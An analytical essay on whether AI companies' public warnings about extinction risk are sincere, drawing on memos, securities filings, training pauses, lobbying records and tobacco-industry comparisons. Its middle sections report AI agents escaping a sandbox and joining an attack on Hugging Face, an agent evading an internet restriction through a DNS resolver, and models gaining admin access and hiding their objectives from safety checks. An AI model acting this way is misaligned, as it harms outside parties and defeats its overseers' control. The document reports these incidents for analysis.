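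If the memos are right, Altman exaggerated how careful OpenAI was. They don't suggest that he privately thought AI was safe, so they don't undermine the warnings about AI risk that critics usually attack. Sutskever reportedly told a board member that Altman shouldn't have his finger "on the button", and Fortune (2025) repeats a slightly different version of the remark from the journalist Karen Hao. The remark makes sense only if Sutskever thought the technology could be dangerous.

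### Page, Zuckerberg and a complaint about Anthropic

Evidence about the private views of executives who dismiss the danger is much thinner, and nearly all of it is recollection. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly accepted in private that AI might replace humanity, and called efforts to prevent this "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". Musk and Max Tegmark have described hearing him argue along these lines. Both disagreed with him, and Musk later founded a rival to Google's AI business, so they may not have put his case as he would. If their accounts are accurate, Page doesn't fit any of the predictions neatly. He took the possibility of extinction seriously but wasn't worried, because he saw machines as the next step in evolution.

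Mark Zuckerberg is a better example of a strategic claim. Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* recounts that in 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting with several of Facebook's AI researchers to persuade him to tone down his warnings. According to Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook might harm the world with AI. He was trying to protect his business, but nothing in the story suggests that he secretly shared Musk's fears. Two years later he publicly called the warnings hysterical, and someone who sincerely believed that would also have wanted Musk to stop.

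*Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, an online post by a critic of Anthropic, alleges that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sounds calmer in private than in public. According to the post, Clark talks about alignment publicly but hardly differs from OpenAI's lobbyists on existential risk when meeting officials. The post describes no particular meeting and invites Anthropic's employees to ask for themselves. If Samin is right, Anthropic has not been fully frank with governments. But the allegation would also undermine the theory that Anthropic warns about AI to get favourable rules, because a company with that plan would give its strongest warnings to the people who write the rules.

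### Under oath and under liability

People have more reason to be careful when they could be prosecuted for a false statement. Altman was under oath at the May 2023 Senate hearing where he proposed licences for AI developers. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 line about the greatest threat to humanity's existence and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs. Altman responded by talking about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, then pointed out that Altman hadn't named his worst fear, and Altman said that the technology could "go quite wrong" and do significant harm to the world. He said this only after being prompted, although fear of extinction would have been his best argument for licences.

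Securities filings offer a broader test. A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must publish a prospectus listing its "risk factors", the things that could hurt its business. Anthropic published one on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the prospectus warns that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company acknowledges this concern "within our organization".

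The State of AI, a news site, argues that a risk factor differs from Anthropic's earlier talk of extinction because it is a legal statement of what managers think could go wrong. The earlier talk had few consequences for the company and helped it stand out as the careful lab. The distinction is real, but the law also pushes companies to list too many risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a prospectus misstates or omits an important fact, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Omitting a risk that comes true can therefore be very expensive, and a company saves almost nothing by leaving it out.

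Anthropic's lawyers also had to consider what its executives had already said. Amodei had publicly put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 25%, so if the prospectus had ignored the subject, an investor who lost money in an AI disaster would have had clear grounds for complaint. If a sincere company in this position would include the warning 95% of the time and a cynical one 85% of the time, someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should end up only 53% confident that Anthropic is sincere. The warning is therefore weak evidence of sincerity, though denying the danger would have counted strongly against the company.

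The length of the risk factors section is also weak evidence. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in Anthropic's section, more than four times as many as in Meta's prospectus. But Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker that isn't accused of endangering people, used 50,400.

The filing's statements about past events are more informative, since a company gains no legal protection by inventing embarrassing facts. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. One of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and read somebody's personal information. The company also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this might reduce its ability to measure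 how well aligned they are. These admissions support the milder parts of its public warnings but are not direct evidence about extinction.

Readers disagreed about how alarming the filing was. Mills called its risk factors the wildest in the history of such offerings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing played down the danger "quite a lot" to make Anthropic sound like a normal company, by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Both can be right, because Mills was comparing Anthropic with other companies and Mowshowitz was comparing it with its own public statements. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic toned down its message for investors, the audience its warnings are most often assumed to be meant to impress.

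The founders' letter at the front of the prospectus fits the advertising theory better, because it is close to the sales pitch that critics describe. In it, the founders describe building AI as harnessing "cognition itself" and reason that anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good.

The table compares Anthropic's filing with those of other companies. The entries for Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia summarise the annual reports they filed in 2024 and early 2025.

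| Company | AI risks in its filings | Public tone on extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Misuse, loss of control, and catastrophic or existential risk | Alarmed |
| OpenAI | Not yet public | Alarmed in 2015 and 2023, calmer in 2024, alarmed again in 2026 |
| Microsoft | Flawed algorithms, biased data and harmful content, leading to lawsuits or a damaged reputation | Mostly calm |
| Alphabet | Ethical, technical and legal problems that could hurt its brands | Mixed: leaders of Google DeepMind have warned of extinction |
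| Meta | Misinformation, bias, harmful content and new regulation | Dismissive |
| Nvidia | Misuse by others, and social and ethical concerns that could slow the adoption of AI | Dismissive |

The filings of Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia roughly match what their leaders say in public. Lawyers tend to include too much in filings, so the absence of extinction from these is modest evidence that the companies aren't hiding a serious private fear of it. The evidence is only modest because lawyers also copy the conventions of earlier filings, and there was no convention of mentioning extinction before Anthropic did so.

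Alphabet is the exception, since its filings express less alarm about AI than its own AI researchers do. SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company xAI, may be another. Its risk factors filled 38 pages to Anthropic's 93, and Mills describes Anthropic as the first company in modern history to go to such "existential extremes", which implies that SpaceX's filing was milder than Musk's speeches. Risk factors are about harm to a particular business, and lawyers have little reason to worry about lawsuits over a catastrophe that shareholders wouldn't survive. A mild filing therefore doesn't necessarily show that the public alarm is exaggerated, though a critic could read it that way.

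OpenAI submitted a draft prospectus to regulators in 2026, but the draft is confidential, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO*. In September the company ruled out a listing that year, with Altman warning about safety (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that by December OpenAI planned to list in the first half of 2027 and had cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion because investors were less interested than it had expected. Weak demand might have contributed to the delay, but nobody has shown that OpenAI knew about it in September.

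### Agreements not to criticise

Former employees are an obvious source of private remarks, but for years OpenAI asked people who were leaving to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo took that risk by not signing.

The journalist Kelsey Piper exposed these terms in Vox in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known that the company could take back people's shares. Piper then reported that his signature was on corporate documents that gave it this power. He may have signed them without reading closely, but they are hard to reconcile with his public statement. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Anthropic had put similar clauses in some severance agreements, and said in July 2024 that it would not enforce them against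 anyone who raised safety concerns.

The agreements would have suppressed evidence for either theory, because former employees would have broken their promise by saying that people at the company laughed about extinction or that they were terrified and wouldn't admit it. Since May 2024, the best-known former employees to speak out have accused OpenAI of recklessness rather than of faking its fears. That is some evidence of sincerity, though worried people are also the most likely to go public.

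California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of opposing whistleblower protections while presenting itself as a supporter of strict oversight, though Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

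The California law will probably do more to reveal hidden dangers than faked ones. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, and it protects reports to managers and the authorities, not to newspapers. An engineer would have a good claim to protection for reporting that the company was concealing a dangerous model, but not for reporting that the chief executive had joked that extinction was just marketing.

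### Who has looked, and where

The tobacco archive holds 14 million documents, while the public record on AI consists of some emails and court exhibits, Sutskever's seventy pages and Amodei's notes. Interested parties chose much of the AI record, with Musk's lawyers and OpenAI each publishing what supported their own case. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* objects to how Musk's side quoted Brockman's private diary. The most revealing emails about danger also date from 2015 to 2017, when OpenAI had almost nothing to sell. Little comparable has come out from 2023 or 2026, when executives made their most prominent warnings.

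Still, the apparent absence of an email in which Altman admitted that he didn't believe in the danger is more informative because Musk's lawyers had every reason to look for one and could demand documents from OpenAI. Such an email would have been extremely useful to Musk, who accused Altman of winning his money and support with false promises. Two weeks into the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported no "smoking-gun document" of any kind.

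No comparable lawsuit has given outsiders a reason to search Meta's or Nvidia's files for private worry about extinction. Exxon's scientists made accurate forecasts of global warming for decades before the public learned of them, so the fact that no such document has surfaced from an AI company that dismisses the danger is weak evidence that the company has no private worries. The FTC's subpoenas of October 2026 may not change this, because they went to OpenAI and Anthropic.

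## What the speakers gave up, and what they did when rules were proposed

Few private documents have come out, but companies' actions are public. An executive who warns of catastrophe is easier to believe if they also give up money because of that risk. This reasoning has limits, which economists have roughly worked out.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed cheap talk, meaning messages that the sender gives up nothing to send and that nobody can check, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose an expert knows how dangerous a product is on a scale from 0 to 1, and a regulator thinks every level equally likely. The regulator wants a response that matches the danger, while the expert always wants one 0.1 stronger. If the regulator believed the expert's numbers, the expert would exaggerate, so the regulator discounts them. In the standard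 version of the model, the expert can convey at most whether the danger is above or below 0.3. If the expert wants a response at least 0.25 stronger, the regulator learns nothing.

Cheap talk can therefore carry some information, but less as the speaker's interests diverge from the listener's. That divergence is harder to judge with AI, because people disagree about whether an AI company gains from exaggerating danger or from playing it down.

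Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how an action can be more convincing than words. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but they can infer it from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as studying is harder for less able people. A difficult or expensive action reveals nothing if it is equally difficult or expensive for everyone.

The table below uses invented figures. A company gains $100 million in business and goodwill if people believe it cares about safety. A sincere company also values the safety gained from a six-week delay at $90 million and from a year-long halt at $400 million, while a cynical company places no value on safety itself.

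| Act | Money cost | Sincere company's net gain | Cynical company's net gain | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a worried essay | $1 million | $99 million | $99 million | Both |
| Delay a model by six weeks | $150 million | $40 million | −$50 million | Only the sincere one |
| The same delay, when it also avoids an $80 million lawsuit | $70 million | $120 million | $30 million | Both |
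| Stop for a year | $1 billion | −$500 million | −$900 million | Neither |

Only the second act distinguishes the two companies. The third, a delay, looks the same from outside whichever company does it, so anyone judging a delay has to ask what else the company gained from it. Even the sincere company won't stop for a year, so continuing to build doesn't show that a lab is lying.

### The 2023 pause letter

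In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Kayser-Bril's complaint that none of the signing executives paused such training is only partly fair.

Musk probably did not break the letter's terms, although his behaviour looks bad. He had incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March, thirteen days before the date on the letter, and he announced the company in July. Its first model, Grok, came out in November and scored below GPT-4 on xAI's own tests. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, also signed and released new language models within weeks, but these were far weaker than GPT-4. Most other signatories could not have trained anything the letter covered.

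Musk gave up almost nothing by signing the appeal for a pause, which would have held back OpenAI while he hired staff and bought chips. He later said he had expected the appeal to be futile. His signature is therefore very weak evidence that he was sincere, although he had already feared AI for nine years.

Dario Amodei didn't sign. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he explains that the idea made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. The argument is respectable, and it also suited his company, which was trying to catch up with OpenAI.

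### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. In July, thousands of its agents broke out of a sandbox, a closed testing environment, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. As Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, OpenAI then paused training for two weeks from late July while it improved its security. It announced the pause on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives another reason for caution, early evidence that the company's coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its own safety rules.

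On 20 September another agent got around a restriction on internet access while searching for information. It found that it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that turns web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models until 1 October. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, adds that ChatGPT stayed open to customers throughout and that OpenAI abandoned the affected training run instead of resuming it.

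The two pauses add up to about 25 days, a little over a quarter of the gap between the leading labs if they are three months apart. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", which is believable.

However, a cynical company might well have paused too. OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, including some government systems, and another escape could have brought lawsuits or worse. According to ABC News, when the Associated Press asked what the labs stood to gain from their warnings, an OpenAI spokesperson mentioned the recent pause, so the company was already using the pause to win trust. The pauses resemble the third row of the table more than the second.

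A shortage of computing power may have been another motive. In September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) points out that OpenAI had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much capacity. A company short of computing power loses less by pausing research, since it can use some of the chips this frees to serve customers.

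OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is slightly better evidence. The model had become more persistent, and the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for avoiding unauthorised behaviour. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The timing was convenient, but a company gives up sales by withholding a finished model, and no outsider had yet found this one doing anything wrong.

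### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic has delayed work when no new accident forced it to. In November Amodei revealed that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes his argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is again assumed to be three months, six weeks is nearly half of it.

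He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help build better ones. The wait is meant as a first step against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little human control. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long. A sincere company might choose a shorter wait because it feared falling behind, but so might a company that wanted credit for caution while giving up little.

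Investors did not act as if any of this would cost Anthropic much. Its shares had dipped below their offer price of $83 the week before, but they rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news, adding some $80 billion to the value of a company worth around a trillion dollars. One morning's trading is weak evidence because shares move for many reasons, but investors should have been selling if the delay had badly hurt Anthropic's prospects.

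Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to start six weeks earlier. The outside evaluators Amodei offered to embed in the company could check claims of this kind, which makes them a more useful commitment than the delay. Any company that hosts evaluators gives up some staff time and a little secrecy, but a dishonest one also risks being found out.

### Proposals to limit everyone

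Amodei's September essay had asked for joint limits on the rate of progress. His next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. He still called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". But by the end of the year he was asking for a good deal more than in January, when, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), he thought transparency laws were the right place to start.

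OpenAI's requests grew in a similar way. The Decoder reports that Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted an international body able to slow development. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

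They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, as Pachocki had proposed the week before. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and perplexity measures how well it predicts the actual next word, with lower scores being better. A model that typically gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. The logarithm of perplexity is called the "pretraining loss". Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores, which was a small sacrifice. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him admitting that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

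Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three problems:

- Loss misses whatever a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so a limit would have stopped it first, yet it scored 137 to o3's 149.
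- A lab could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable.
- A cap would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misbehaving models.

An independent estimate supports his first point. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight models over time and found that models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open models did overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading labs' models, a perplexity cap would at most halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov doubts that this can be assumed.

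Kaplan's objections seem technically sound, and he didn't use them as a reason to do nothing. He also wanted labs to track finished models' abilities, their skill at evading monitors, and how much they speed up AI research.

A company that asks for a joint limit gives up nothing until its rivals do too. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Asking may even help the company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, stresses that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Anthropic emphasised limiting the rate of progress, which tends to keep the companies in the same order and so suits the leader. OpenAI emphasised limiting the level of capability, which binds the leader first and so suits companies that are behind. The match between each company's proposal and its interests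 could be a coincidence, and each has said it is open to the other's ideas, but it is a reason to let neither of them write the rule.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's most expensive decision was about how the US Department of Defense could use Claude, not about pacing. Anthropic had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million, and wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation normally meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might control. Anthropic refused, and the government carried out the threat in late February 2026.

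The contract was small for a company of Anthropic's size, but the designation also frightened off other customers who did business with the military, and Anthropic's finance chief told a court that it could reduce the year's revenue by billions of dollars. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's own designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

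Anthropic also benefited, as its app went to the top of Apple's US chart within days and OpenAI, which made its own Pentagon deal almost immediately, faced a backlash. But Anthropic could not have counted on these benefits, and it knew about the threat before it refused. A company that cared only about money would probably have signed. Its refusal is the best evidence so far that Anthropic will give up money to keep a limit it has set.

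The dispute is much weaker evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe their warnings about extinction. Someone might refuse to help with domestic surveillance while privately thinking that talk of superintelligence was nonsense. The dispute bears on those warnings only by making the leaders more credible in general.

### Positions on actual bills

Companies that want safety rules should support some of them when legislators propose them. The laws and bills in the table vary widely in strictness. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for makers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice spells out how to comply. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required safety plans for models that cost over $100 million to train and let the state sue over catastrophic harm. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and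 report serious incidents, and the final version of New York's RAISE Act is similar. Pre-emption is when a federal law overrides state laws.

By early December 2026 members of Congress had also put forward three major proposals for a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models. According to Transformer, none was yet law and none would override stronger state rules. Because these proposals are new, the last column shows what each company has asked of Congress in general.

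| Company | Public line on catastrophic risk | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Pre-emption | Federal law in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Serious | Lobbied to soften it, then signed the code | Opposed | Did not oppose; wanted federal or EU compliance to count instead | Welcomed the final version | For | Shared limits and safety cases |
| Anthropic | Serious | Signed the code | Said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs | Endorsed | Welcomed the final version | Against, unless the federal rules are strong | Five principles, with states free to go further |
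| Google | Mixed | Signed the code, with complaints | Opposed | No clear position | No clear position | For | Google DeepMind has called for limits |
| Meta | Dismissive | Refused to sign the code | Opposed | Called it a positive step after it passed | An alliance it co-founded opposed it | For | No clear position |
| Microsoft | Mostly calm | Signed the code | No clear position | No clear position | No clear position | For | No clear position |
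| Nvidia | Dismissive | No clear position | No clear position | No clear position | No clear position | For | One national standard |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Dismissive | Critical | Opposed | Critical | Opposed | For | A light national rulebook |

A company with "no clear position" on a bill was not necessarily neutral. Trade groups opposed several of these bills, and a company can oppose a law through the dues it pays to such a group without doing so in its own name.

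Anthropic's record fits its warnings best, but the rules it supported often required little of it. It endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, early enough to matter, but the law mostly required what Anthropic already did. It was lukewarm on SB 1047, which would have required more. It first asked legislators to remove the state's power to act before a disaster had happened, and gave qualified approval only after they had weakened the bill. Musk, by contrast, said publicly that California should probably pass SB 1047, although it would have covered xAI. He called this a tough decision that would upset some people, and his support for the bill deserves more credit than his signature on the pause letter.

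OpenAI's actions have been the least consistent with its warnings. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Later that month he said OpenAI might have to leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the remark within days. A year later the company opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models.

Some of this reflects a consistent position, since a person can sincerely want strict rules for future machines and few for present ones. The Decoder quotes Altman, Brockman and Sutskever warning against applying the standards meant for superintelligence "to technology far below this bar". This position also suits the commercial interests of a company that sells present machines very well.

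The preference for federal law has the same ambiguity. A single rulebook would be simpler, but Congress had passed nothing comparable, so pre-emption could have meant no rules for years. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed the federal framework that OpenAI put before policymakers and found that it specified pre-emption in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements and assessors needed to make the rest work. The part that would save the company money was therefore ready to use before the part that would bind it. Nathan Calvin, whose group OpenAI had subpoenaed, told Fortune (2026) that the ideas on audits and incident reports in another OpenAI policy paper were a genuine improvement, but he also pointed to Brockman's donations to the campaign for lighter rules.

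Meta, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz have been more consistent than OpenAI. They say the danger is small, and they oppose most laws meant to reduce it. Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity is a "category error". But their consistency, like Andreessen Horowitz's donations, is weak evidence of what they believe.

### Promises that companies later weakened

A company can also signal sincerity by tying its own hands in advance, provided the knot holds. Several did not.

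In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It dissolved the team less than a year later, after both leaders left, and Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that share. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across the company. In April 2025 it changed its safety framework so that it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, and to announce any relaxation.

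In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Its executives cited global competition and said democracies should lead in AI.

Anthropic's retreat was the most significant because its promise had been the strongest. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, it replaced this commitment with a looser arrangement of published goals and risk reports. Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Earlier, Dustin Moskovitz had come away from a conversation with Amodei thinking that Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier forward with a launch. Anthropic later did so, though it had never made that promise publicly.

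All three companies gave roughly the same reason, that others would not wait. That may well be true, but it was equally true when they made the promises, and people gave them credit for those promises in the meantime. A pledge that a company keeps only until it becomes burdensome is no real commitment, and outsiders should discount new pledges accordingly. The six-week delay in pretraining partly restores Anthropic's credit, since it acted alone after saying that acting alone no longer made sense.

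If rivals are the real obstacle, a sincere company should want a law that binds every company, with inspections and penalties. Supporting a strict bill while it can still pass would therefore be a better test of sincerity than another voluntary promise. So far, employees who resigned and gave up shares have given clearer signs of sincerity than any of their employers.

### What would make a dismissal believable

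People rarely apply this test to those who say the danger is negligible, though it works equally well on them. To pass, a sceptic with a stake in AI has to do something that would mean giving up little if they really thought AI was safe, but a lot if they were only pretending.

Accepting liability comes close to showing that a company believes its own claims of low risk. Suppose a company agrees to pay for any disaster its models cause, up to $10 billion, and buys insurance so that it can't escape by going bankrupt. If its leaders believe the yearly chance of such a disaster is one in 100,000, they expect to lose $100,000 a year, compared with $100 million if they secretly believe it is one in 100. A company that sincerely thinks the risk is low can therefore easily afford the promise. Liability can't cover extinction, since nobody would be left to collect, but a company that was wrong about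 extinction would probably be wrong about smaller disasters too.

SB 1047 would have exposed developers to something like this, and Meta and Andreessen Horowitz fought it. They had honest reasons to oppose it. The bill imposed other duties, defendants pay lawyers even when they win, and Meta could not control what strangers did with models it had given away. So their opposition doesn't show that they had a hidden fear. But neither has offered a narrower form of liability, which would have been an easy way to show confidence.

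It would also help if Meta gave outside evaluators the access that Anthropic has promised, and if Nvidia supported laws requiring its customers to report serious accidents. If the danger is imaginary, the evaluators will find nothing and the accident reports will contain little of concern.

Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 because he thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence, and he started a company that uses a different approach. He staked his career on that belief, so he almost certainly holds it. But leaving Meta doesn't show what he thinks would happen if he succeeded. For his assurances about the safety of his own machines to be as credible as his doubts about language models, he would need to accept some constraint at his new company, such as outside testing.

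## Scoring the three kinds of claim against the historical pattern

Goldberg and Vandenberg meant their list of 28 tactics to help people recognise new cases of manufactured doubt. Anyone who applies it to AI needs an honest campaign as a control, because a tactic that honest campaigners also use is poor evidence of dishonesty. The campaign against smoking is suitable because its central claim, that smoking kills, is true, and few people doubt that the campaigners believed it.

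Anti-tobacco campaigners were also good at politics. *Advocacy counterstrategies to tobacco industry interference in policymaking* (Matthes, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 studies of campaigners resisting the industry's influence on laws. In 22 of them, campaigners exposed the industry's conduct or false claims, often through press conferences, opinion articles and advertisements. In ten, they approached decision-makers directly. Costa Rican campaigners brought in an official from Panama's health ministry to testify that higher taxes had not increased smuggling. *Historic tobacco legislation in Israel* approvingly quotes Judith Mackay, a leader of the movement, on the need for health professionals to master "the corridors of power".

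Some anti-smoking campaigners also misled people. In 2006, as Siegel recounts, the group Action on Smoking and Health claimed that 30 minutes of secondhand smoke could raise a nonsmoker's risk of a fatal heart attack to that of a smoker. The experiment it cited found no change in resting blood flow to the heart. It did find a change in how the arteries worked, but a single fatty meal can also cause that change. Another group's fact sheet equated 20 minutes of exposure with "smoking a pack a day". Long-term exposure does raise the risk of heart disease by 20% to 50%, so these campaigners were exaggerating a real danger.

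The table scores twelve tactics that outsiders can look for in the debate about AI. Asterisks mark the five that Goldberg and Vandenberg found in all their historical cases. "Partly" means the evidence is incomplete, disputed or borderline.

| Tactic | Capability hype | Risk alarm | Risk dismissal | Anti-smoking campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack study design* | Not found | Not found | Not found: objections to forecasts concern real flaws | Not found |
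| Misrepresent data* | Documented: Google's Gemini video | Partly: GPT-4 CAPTCHA story left out human help | Not found on AI risk | Documented: 30-minute claim |
| Recruit reputable people* | Partly: Microsoft's "Sparks" paper | Documented: 2023 extinction statement | Partly: article whose authors had undisclosed company ties | Documented: Panamanian official |
| Use hyperbolic language* | Documented: "cognition itself" | Documented: "lights out for all of us" | Documented: AI likened to microwaves | Documented: "smoking a pack a day" |
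| Influence government* | Documented: promises at Senate hearings | Documented: Public First | Documented: Leading the Future | Documented: lobbying |
| Court the mass media | Documented: launch videos | Documented: open letters | Documented: paid influencers | Documented: press conferences |
| Pose as a defender of health or truth | Partly: promises of huge public benefits | Documented: Anthropic as the careful lab | Documented: calls for evidence before rules | Documented: health charities |
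| Attack opponents | Not found | Partly: sceptics likened to tobacco's defenders | Documented: "Doomer Industrial Complex" | Documented: Siegel called a traitor |
| Invoke liberty or overregulation | Not found | Not found | Documented: complaints about red tape | Partly: a constitutional right to health |
| Suppress incriminating information | Partly: Nate allegedly hid its human workers | Partly: OpenAI's agreements not to criticise it | Partly: Microsoft's silence on Bing Chat | Not found |
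| Hide one's involvement | Not found | Partly: Public First Action's unnamed donors | Documented: Build American AI's hidden payments | Not found |
| Question causation despite strong evidence | Not found | Not found | Partly: demands for proof of a forecast | Not found |

Risk dismissal has seven documented tactics, risk alarm five and capability hype four. But the anti-smoking campaign also has seven, including four of the five that Goldberg and Vandenberg consider the strongest sign of inauthentic doubt. By that standard, the campaign looks more suspicious than anyone in the AI industry, so the totals are nearly worthless.

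Lobbying illustrates the problem. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports that eleven big technology companies spent over $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025. But Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counts 1,448 lobbyists working on AI for software and services companies that year, only 30% of all AI lobbyists, because clients in virtually every sector of the economy lobbied on AI too.

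The useful rows are those where the control scores "not found" and at least one kind of AI claim does not. These rows cover suppressing information, hiding one's involvement and questioning causation. Risk dismissal scores worst on them, with one tactic documented and two partly documented. Risk alarm has two partly documented, and capability hype has one. The difference is real but small, because the one documented tactic hid a sponsor rather than a danger.

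Risk dismissal would score worse if the table covered social media. Tech Policy Press' *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma and Oil Tactics* accuses Meta of spinning a study of political polarisation by asking only whether Facebook was the unambiguous cause. Kayser-Bril reports that experts for Meta and YouTube argued at a March 2026 trial that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for harm from addictive design. These cases are a reason to watch how Meta handles evidence about AI, but they aren't evidence that Meta has misrepresented AI risk.

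Two careful people could also fill in the table differently. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, pairs of researchers labelled 100 news articles with 27 ways companies capture regulation, from hyping technology to playing down its harms. Before discussing their answers, the paired researchers chose exactly the same labels for 21 articles and had no label in common for 35. With that much disagreement, a gap of one or two cells between columns isn't meaningful.

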